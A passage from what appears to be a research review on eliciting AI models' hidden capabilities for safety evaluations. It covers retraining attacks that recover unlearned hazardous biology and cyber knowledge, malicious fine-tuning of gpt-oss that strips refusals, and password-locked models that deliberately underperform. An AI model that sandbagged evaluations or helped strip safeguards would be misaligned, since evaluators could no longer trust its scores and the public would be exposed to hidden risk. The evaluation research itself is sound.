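Most of these tests are about facts, but Lampinen and colleagues also tested a procedure, which is closer to the skills that evaluators want to measure. They invented an operation that resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. It turns a term *cx*^*e* into (*c* + *e*)*x*^(*e* + 2), so 3*x*⁴ becomes 7*x*⁶. The test used combinations of functions that did not appear in the examples. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when there were only a few examples, but adding more steadily improved fine-tuning and made little difference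 to prompting. Surprisingly, the models did about as well on new combinations as on new examples of familiar ones, which suggests that the main problem for this procedure was the number of examples rather than their variety.

### Adding the model's own conclusions to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model write out conclusions that follow from the training data, and added these to the training set. They did this in two ways:

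- For each sentence, the model wrote rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax", it could conclude that zax are shorter than trillips.
- For each document, the model also received the rest of the dataset and worked out what followed from combining them.

Fine-tuning on the expanded dataset did about as well as prompting on the reversed celebrity questions, and better on the simple comparisons and syllogisms. On the large dataset, it beat prompting in many cases. It also helped the smaller Gemini model.

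The added text contained no outside facts about the invented words, because every conclusion in it came from the original data. In effect, the researchers used a model's own reasoning to broaden the elicitation set. An evaluator could do the same without collecting new examples.

But someone has to decide what kinds of conclusion to add. The instructions for rewriting single sentences included an example of a reversal, which was one of the things the researchers tested. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a more mechanical method, training models on text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals, but they too were addressing a problem they already knew about.

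In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether adding conclusions about some facts also helps a model with other facts. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented facts but added conclusions about only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Even on the first set, they think the improvement on the hardest reversals probably came from added sentences that exactly matched the test questions.

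Training the model to reason in writing before answering worked better. The training used reinforcement learning on questions about the first set of facts, and the model improved almost as much on questions about the second. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as when it had the facts in its prompt. This fits the earlier result with Countdown, where the model also seemed to carry over a general way of working.

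Reasoning was much less effective for reversals that had no indirect route to the answer. When asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed people it had learned about and checked each one's description against the question. This works only if the model lists the right person and describes them correctly. The reasoning model did better than the model that had only been fine-tuned, but much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. The fine-tuned-only model didn't improve even with 16 attempts per question, so repeated sampling would not have revealed that it had learned the facts.

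### Experiments in which fine-tuning did as well or better

Earlier researchers often compared prompting a very large model with fine-tuning a much smaller one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same seven OPT models from Meta, which have between 125 million and 30 billion weights, and gave each method 16 examples.

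One task was natural language inference, as in some of the FLAN tests. The examples came from a standard dataset, RTE or MNLI, and the out-of-domain test used pairs of sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, for example, but neither implies the other. The table shows how far fine-tuning was ahead of prompting on this test, averaged over ten sets of examples:

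| Weights in the model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 points | 1 point |
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Fine-tuning was clearly ahead with the mid-sized models, but not with the largest one. Part of its lead arose because the smaller models learned poorly from prompts, often doing no better than if they had given the same answer every time. Current models are much better at in-context learning, so fine-tuning may not have the same lead with them. *TART* (Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues) also reports that in-context learning consistently did worse than task-specific training on the same examples.

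The results depended heavily on which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from a training run) Mosbach and colleagues kept. When they kept the one that did best on the original dataset, only the largest models did well on the misleading pairs. Smaller models also did well when they chose the checkpoint by its performance on the misleading pairs, and as few as 50 of those pairs were enough to identify good checkpoints. This could help an evaluator who has some examples of an untrained task but not enough to train on.

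Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that models were fine-tuned too briefly in several comparisons where prompting did better, in one case for a single pass through the data. They compared prompting and fine-tuning on artificial languages, in which a grammar determines which strings of symbols are allowed. The languages were new, so the models couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

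The experiment covered 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. A model counted as having learned a language if it assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with a single error. The score for this separation runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With enough training examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, although prompting came close in a few.

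Fine-tuning did better on-distribution, as the bounding argument predicts, but its lead disappeared when the test language differed from the training language. When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with the fewest changes.

### New information and existing skills

The results differ partly because the experiments tested different things. Lampinen and colleagues gave models new facts and tested whether they could draw conclusions that the facts implied. Mosbach and colleagues used 16 examples of a task, which is far too few to teach a model English, so the examples mostly showed the model how to use what it had learned in pretraining. That is much closer to what an evaluator does in capability elicitation. Fine-tuning in their experiments worked well even on unfamiliar examples.

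Many of the prompts in the reversal experiments supply the knowledge being tested, as the French-English dictionary would, so they wouldn't count as reasonable under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. If a model fails without the facts in its prompt, a better-worded question wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden ability.

The results show that a model can do worse after fine-tuning on a dataset than with the same dataset in its prompt. Adding the model's own conclusions to the training data often closed the gap, so suitable weights exist, but ordinary training on the stated facts doesn't reliably find them. These experiments don't measure how often the same thing happens with skills a model already has. GPT-4's trouble with celebrities' parents suggests that it can happen with existing knowledge, but recalling a name is a much simpler task than planning a cyberattack.

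Someone trying to misuse a model also has less reason to care whether knowledge was already in the model or supplied to it, because they can paste a technical manual into the prompt. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on the manual and then tests it without the text, the score could be well below what that person would get. The evaluator should also test the original model with the manual in its prompt and keep the higher score.

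## Recovering unlearned facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a transfer experiment in which any improvement almost certainly comes from knowledge the model already had. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* studies unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers are interested in unlearning because users can get around refusals, and repeating pretraining without the dangerous text is expensive.

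If an unlearned model can't answer a question, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or still there but hidden from ordinary questions. Deeb and Roger illustrate the difference with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If unlearning had removed this date, the model's final weights would be the same as if the true date had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another), *U* is the unlearning procedure, *θ* is the weights before unlearning, and *Y* is the correct answer. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger looked for signs that the information was still there.

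### Facts that give no clue to one another

Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If retraining an unlearned model on the first fact restores its knowledge of Pac-Man's release date, that date must still have been in the weights.

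| Dataset | Contents | Why some facts don't reveal others |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Each event has its own date |
| MMLU | Questions on many subjects | Each part covers different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and cybersecurity that bear on dangerous uses | The researchers removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | The years are random |

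Removing overlapping questions from WMDP was costly. Only 785 of 3,260 questions survived, and most of those discarded didn't really overlap with another.

The people in Random Birthdays are invented, so a model can't have seen them in pretraining, which allows a check that the other datasets don't. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after the same retraining, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining therefore taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays.

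Small overlaps can still invalidate the test. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while training the model normally on other text. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text. The third trains the model on wrong answers.

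The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This includes MMLU, where the held-out questions came from subjects the retraining hadn't covered.

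The recovery rate is higher than the recovery share because it includes points the model could earn by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. The model would have recovered about 37 of the original 45 points above guessing, a recovery share of about 81%.

Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. In one test, unlearning with RMU was so strong that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of its accuracy on dates.

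Random Birthdays was the exception, with a recovery rate below 35% with gradient difference and wrong answers, which is close to chance. The model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such learning is shallow and easy to undo. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports this with results from two models that can read images. Facts added by fine-tuning were mostly lost in the first pass of unlearning, while facts from pretraining were lost much more slowly.

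Retraining might also have raised scores by teaching the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. That trick can't explain the recovery of dates, since every answer choice is a four-digit year.

### A model that hides some birthdays but not others

Retraining might work merely because the model follows one broad rule, such as getting all birthdays wrong. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model that had to hide some birthdays while still answering questions about others. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the information in the first half.

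Before unlearning, the model recalled the birthdays with 98% accuracy. Afterward, it scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to unlearn and 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining it on some of the unlearned birthdays raised its score on the rest of them to 83%, about the same as on the birthdays it was meant to keep.

Deeb and Roger warn that retraining could still fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of its network. Recent work suggests that unlearning methods can have a similar effect. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing RMU with a combination of newer methods. The recovery shares below use the original model's score as the ceiling.

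| Facts | Unlearning method | Original score | After unlearning | After retraining | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Dates | Newer combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity | Newer combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
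| Biology | Newer combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the model's internal activity. It varies a great deal along a few directions that many facts share, and much less along other directions that are more specific to individual facts. Older methods mainly change the shared directions, so retraining on some facts reverses the change for the rest. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of a change that retraining undoes after *T* steps is

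1 − *e*^(−*c*σ²*T*)

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction and *c* is a constant. If retraining undoes 90% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

The newer methods' low scores also suggest that retraining doesn't teach many test-taking tricks, because such tricks should have raised these scores too. But they don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues designed their method to withstand this kind of retraining, and the facts could still be in the weights even if training on other facts doesn't recover them.

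### The form of the question

The facts used for retraining may need to resemble the hidden ones in form more than in subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had models unlearn facts about ten invented authors, then tested whether the models could give the authors' full names. They compared two kinds of retraining:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born
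- questions asking for the full names of different authors

The second kind consistently recovered more of the names. In one case, the first kind recovered nothing even after many steps, although its examples contained the missing names.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is ...") more than the names themselves. Retraining on questions with the same wording restored both the wording and the names. When the researchers reworded the questions in varied ways before unlearning, recovery was much weaker.

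The model learned the details about the authors during fine-tuning, so facts learned in pretraining may behave differently. Still, the result fits Chapman's finding that format affected GPT-3.5's chess performance. Deeb and Roger used only multiple-choice questions for both retraining and held-out testing, so their high recovery rates don't show how well recovery carries over to other kinds of questions.

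### Weight changes compared with prompts

Recovering a fact by retraining shows that it was in the weights, but not that any prompt could have brought it out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared five prompting methods with six ways of changing a model's weights or internal activity, using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned biology knowledge. The fine-tuning did not use the prompts, so the prompts stand in for ones that an evaluator hasn't thought of.

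The better of two fine-tuning runs did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompting method that it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that method on 60 of the 65.

The next table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. The last column gives the best result from any of the six ways of changing the model.

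| Unlearning method | No elicitation | Best prompt | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For most of the unlearned models, changing the model gave a far higher estimate than any prompt did. The model unlearned with TAR resisted both changes and prompts, but TAR had left it barely able to write fluently.

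The count of 64 out of 65 overstates the amount of evidence, since almost all the models were saved copies from just eight training runs. The upper bound also failed in some cases:

- On the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt scored 4 points higher than the best change to the model. This is the case most like an ordinary evaluation. The prompt searches used questions like those in the test, while the fine-tuning used biology papers, so a mismatch in the training data may be part of the reason.
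- In a separate test of whether models would comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompting methods on eight of nine models. The exception was a model that somebody had already trained to comply.
- Fine-tuning didn't generally beat a commercial prompting method that works over several messages.

Che and colleagues also tried to predict the models' scores on a different set of biology questions from the AI Security Institute. Once they accounted for each model's ordinary WMDP score, the gains from fine-tuning on WMDP did little to predict scores on the AI Security Institute questions. They conclude that changing a model can be informative about other methods of attack but not necessarily about other tasks.

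### Models that never learned the facts

O'Brien and colleagues produced models that should lack the knowledge altogether. They filtered out documents that contained terms associated with biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents and didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

Training on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged, but it quickly restored the scores of models in which circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge. The filtered models had little such knowledge to recover, so fine-tuning had to teach it to them. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject itself, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

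The filtered models lacked the facts but did well on the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Other experiments compare how quickly unlearned and filtered models learn the missing subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, returned to the level of an unfiltered model within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of text on the subject. A strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that this difference grew with model size.

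However, slow learning is an imperfect sign that a model lacks knowledge of a subject. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose developers filtered the data and also suppressed learning about the subject during pretraining. These models needed more than twice as much fine-tuning to learn it as models whose developers only filtered the data. Both kinds of model should lack the knowledge, so the extra delay probably means that the subject was harder to teach. Recovering independent facts doesn't have this ambiguity, because training a model on some random birthdays can't teach it the others.

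### Why skills may behave differently

Unlearning suppresses a whole set of facts in the same way, so retraining on some of them can recover the others. An ordinary model's errors may have no such common cause. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to match 400 biological terms with their official identifiers, which are essentially arbitrary codes. They then tested it on 379 other terms that it had previously got wrong. Only 5.8% ever became correct, and terms the model had already got right at least once in 50 attempts were more likely to do so.

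Yet ordinary models do have hidden knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to them. But without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Training on unrelated facts may not help much with these failures, because they seem to depend on how the model learned each fact.

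Deeb and Roger's method can't show whether unlearning removes a skill such as programming. Programming problems share techniques, so training a model on some of them teaches it to solve others. Deeb and Roger know of no easy way to divide such a skill into independent parts.

Multi-step skills may transfer less well than recall, because a multiple-choice question about a fact needs only one correct choice, while a long task can fail at any step. If training makes each step 90% reliable and the steps fail independently, a ten-step task succeeds only 35% of the time. A long task may also need something that factual questions never involve, such as the tool calls that Oak got wrong.

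*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It tested unlearned models on direct questions and on questions that require combining several facts. Answers to the second kind were often easier to recover, probably because unlearning blocked the direct route to a fact but left its connections to other facts intact. But these questions combine only a few facts and don't require a model to use tools or recover from its own mistakes.

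## Held-out tasks in practice at METR and OpenAI

Evaluators testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack can't divide that ability into independent parts, as Deeb and Roger did with facts, so they usually have to split whatever tasks they have. In 2024, the evaluation organization METR published guidelines for doing this. In 2025, OpenAI used held-out tasks when it fine-tuned an open model before release to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make it.

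### A suite for practice and a suite for scoring

METR wants a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all that work in advance. The evaluator first gives the model basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. The evaluator then runs the model on a development suite, looks for the most important causes of failure, and tries to remove them with more training or better software. This stage ends when the evaluator has dealt with every major cause, or has dealt with the five biggest and keeps finding new ones. The model attempts the test suite only after this stage is over.

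The test suite has the same purpose as the withheld clusters in the FLAN experiments, except that the evaluator may still correct some failures on it. What METR allows depends on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Cause | Example | What to do on the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug or habit unrelated to the model's underlying ability | The model refuses, or the software cuts off the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success |
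| Tradeoff | A habit or tool that suits some tasks but not others | The model checks every step and runs out of its token allowance | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development suite and accept what remains |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Accept it, after a serious attempt to fix such failures on the development suite |

METR expects a fix to work on nearly all tasks only if the failure is spurious, and this expectation is part of how it defines the term. Getting a model to stop refusing, or teaching it today's date, helps on any task. Correcting a tradeoff can help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model that learns to check its work less may finish more long tasks but make careless mistakes on short ones. Real failures may come from missing knowledge or skill, and learning one technical concept may not help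 with another.

METR suggests identifying a spurious habit by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. The mistakes should also mostly go in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are probably has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions may be a poor judge of difficulty.

A narrow elicitation set might be enough for spurious failures, because training on a few kinds of task can also remove them from other kinds. There is much less reason to expect such training to remove tradeoffs and real failures from other tasks.

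METR's guidelines also suggest a way to avoid depending on transfer. Oak, the model that underperformed only at hacking, often wrote tool calls that the software couldn't interpret, and METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. An evaluator who followed the guidelines would have read the failed hacking runs, seen that the commands never ran, and corrected the problem on the test itself, instead of hoping that training on reasoning problems would fix it.

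Reading the runs is less useful when a model's mistakes are plausible. METR allows evaluators to accept real failures, and many errors by Cedar, the broadly locked model, would look like real failures because Cedar imitates a weaker model. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't affect the final score, but doesn't make this a firm requirement.

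A narrow development suite can also cause an underestimate. METR's rules let evaluators count a real failure against the model if it never appeared during development. Suppose all the development tasks involve writing code, and one test task involves persuading a supplier to deliver early. If the model is bad at persuasion, the evaluator won't have tried to improve it. The evaluator could follow the guidelines and still record a failure that a little training would have removed.

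### When the two scores differ

METR treats a much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite as a warning of overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two. Overfitting here means that the evaluator's fixes work only on the tasks that prompted them. Some of these fixes may even make the model worse at other tasks, so METR recommends also testing a version that the evaluator has fitted less closely to the development suite. In this invented example, the later fixes do harm:

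| Version of the model (invented figures) | Development suite | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Before elicitation | 30% | 30% |
| After a few fixes | 50% | 45% |
| After many more fixes | 75% | 35% |

An evaluator who tested only the first and last versions would see a 5-point improvement on the test suite and might take 35% as the model's limit. The middle version shows that the model can reach at least 45%.

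A gap between the suites can have other causes, such as harder tasks in the test suite. Comparing several versions on the same test suite avoids this problem. Finding no gap isn't very reassuring if the two suites contain the same kinds of task, because the model could do equally well on both and badly on everything else.

Some of METR's other rules guard against scores that are too low. Evaluators may exclude or rerun tasks because of spurious failures, but if the total score is significantly lower afterwards, that is a sign they have gamed the test. They also can't dismiss a high score as memorization just because it is high. At the end, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that any safety margin they have added is large enough.

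METR doesn't require an evaluation team to rule out that another team could find a much better strategy by trying a hundred of them. The test score is therefore not meant to be an upper bound, and the safety margin has to cover the difference between that score and what the best possible prompt could achieve.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way when it published the guidelines. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct or that they respond to fixes as it expects. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

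### METR's experiment with GPT-4

Alongside the guidelines, METR measured how much a modest amount of extra elicitation improves performance. It tested models on 195 tasks in 12 families, none of which it had used to develop its agents. GPT-4 with only pretraining succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. Adding more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step raised the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

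OpenAI's general training therefore accounted for most of the improvement, which supports METR's advice to start with basic fine-tuning. METR tentatively concludes that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable after it has had competent training as an agent.

METR also gives reasons why the true gains could be larger. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, which offered supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small set of weights. Roger had suspected the same limitation in the chess experiment. Few of METR's tasks were dangerous, and dangerous tasks may be less like the ones OpenAI had already trained its models to do, so elicitation might improve performance on them more. A small gain on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that the gain on dangerous tasks would be small.

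### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a 117-billion-parameter model, which allowed anyone to fine-tune it. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

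They relied mainly on reinforcement learning and produced three kinds of model:

- One learned to comply with dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero.
- One also trained on biology, using a mix of public and in-house questions. It practised searching the web and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.
- One trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises like the ones Oak attempted.

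The tests differed from the training data to varying degrees. The results below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Relation to the training data | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Same general subject | Rose from about 0% to above the experts' 20% |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published laboratory procedures) | The training included similar exercises | Below the median expert's 42% |
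| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | New questions written by experts and not available online | Below OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% |
| Professional hacking challenges | Same format but harder | Rose slightly, within the margin of error |
| Attacks on a simulated network | Longer tasks that combine several steps | 0% without hints |

The first increase is so large because the released model had refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Refusals are spurious failures in METR's terms, and a browser helps with many kinds of question, so neither benefit depends much on which biology questions were in the training set. The exercises in finding mistakes targeted a weak skill more specifically, but they didn't bring the model up to the experts' level.

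In 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below the TroubleshootingBench threshold. GPT-6 Astra later exceeded it, apparently on the same test.

### Why the hacking scores hardly moved

The original gpt-oss model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. Even after training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and what it found helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

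Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools, used hints poorly, and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues think more training on hacking made little difference because the model had already been trained extensively as an agent.

METR would count some of these failures as spurious, such as badly formatted tool calls and giving up with many tokens left. Its guidelines say evaluators should correct such failures before drawing conclusions from a low score. But the model still had these problems after training on 264 challenges, so they may have been harder to fix than METR's category implies.

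The zeros on the simulated network could mean that the training didn't carry over at all, or that it helped but not enough to complete a long task. Suppose an attack has ten steps and training raises the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 70%. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each of these evaluations, and a model with a 2.8% chance of success would fail all 30 about 42% of the time. Scoring the individual steps would make this kind of improvement easier to detect.

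Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and they had gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions. Neither raised its scores by more than four percentage points. To estimate the effect of simply trying again, they fitted this curve to the model's results on the professional challenges:

share solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

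Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. The attempts are independent when α is 1, and each additional attempt helps less when α is lower. Solving 75% of the challenges would take an estimated 367 attempts. That many might be practical for an attacker searching public code in private, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

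### A ceiling for biology and a floor for hacking

OpenAI says the biology tests are designed to measure the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but that the model's scores on hacking challenges are probably lower bounds. The lower-bound description is easier to defend, and it probably applies to biology too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. They had many cryptography challenges, for example, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

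OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on a comparison that is less sensitive to this problem. The fine-tuned versions generally scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given o3 or the competing open models the same dangerous training, and they expect most differences in set-up to have favoured gpt-oss. Incomplete elicitation of gpt-oss is therefore less likely to have reversed the result.

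However, the comparison provides little evidence about the absolute level of risk. If OpenAI had also underestimated o3, a model that scored slightly below it could still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a high level of risk.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) later described its part in the review, which covered the methods but not whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

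One of METR's most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI fine-tune gpt-oss on data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests, so a model's risk level might depend heavily on ProtocolQA. In response, OpenAI added the exercises in which the model looks for deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures.

This made the ProtocolQA result more credible, because a complete lack of similar training data could no longer explain a low score. It did not address skills that were still missing from the training set.

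METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. Its table lists eight of them as implemented, though it reports that OpenAI counted nine. Its main remaining criticism is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but didn't share them, so outsiders can't work out how large an underestimate would have changed the classification.

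In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged gpt-oss to be good at the kinds of reasoning it was designed for, but noted many reports that it struggled elsewhere, including with tools. He added that it was hard to be sure, because open models have to be configured properly.

According to OpenAI's instructions, gpt-oss should be used with a particular chat format, and in a long conversation the software should remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Format may therefore matter for gpt-oss, as it did for GPT-3.5 at chess.

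### Helpful-only versions in more recent tests

More recent accounts of testing discuss refusals at length. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests on both the version that OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version. A helpful-only version may not have been trained on the tasks in the test.

The way evaluators count refusals can matter as much as removing them. In another report, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology tests, but outscored a newer model on the questions they did answer. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 70% of the others right:

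| How the evaluator treats refusals (invented figures) | Score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 28% |
| Leaves them out | 70% |
| As right answers | 88% |

Leaving out the refused questions assumes that they are about as hard as the others. They may be harder, since the most dangerous questions could also be the most technical. OpenAI's adjustment for GPT-6 Astra uses the last method in the table, which is also one of METR's options for spurious failures. This adjustment doesn't correct for wrong answers that better elicitation would have turned into right ones.

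### How much held-out families can show

An evaluator could directly test how often elicitation carries over to kinds of task left out of training. They would list all the relevant task families, pick *k* at random, and check each for ability that the original training missed, for instance by fine-tuning another copy of the model on that family and seeing whether its score rises much further. Even if the original training worked on all *k*, it could still have failed on some of the families not picked.

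If elicitation fails on a share *q* of all the families, each random pick has a chance of 1 − *q* of being a success. The chance that all *k* are successes is (1 − *q*)^*k*. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*k* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Families tested, all successful | 95% upper limit on the share where elicitation fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
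| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

With five families, for example, elicitation could fail on 45% of the whole list and still succeed on all five about 5% of the time, since 0.55^5 is about 0.05. Once there are more than about a dozen, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of families. A single failure among 20 families raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

The limit should be calculated from the number of families rather than the number of tasks, because tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. METR's 195 tasks belonged to 12 families, so even a perfect result would give a limit of 22%. Treating each task as an independent sample would give 1.5%, which is far too optimistic. Families can also share a weakness. If all 20 use multiple-choice questions, they provide little more evidence than one family about tasks that require tools.

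The calculation also depends on choosing task families at random, which evaluators rarely do. METR chose tasks that were easy to run and that it expected to be suitably difficult for its agents. It included some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded on at least one of their tasks. That was reasonable for comparing agents, but it would undermine an estimate of how often elicitation fails. A family on which elicitation had failed completely might show no successes, and this rule would exclude it.

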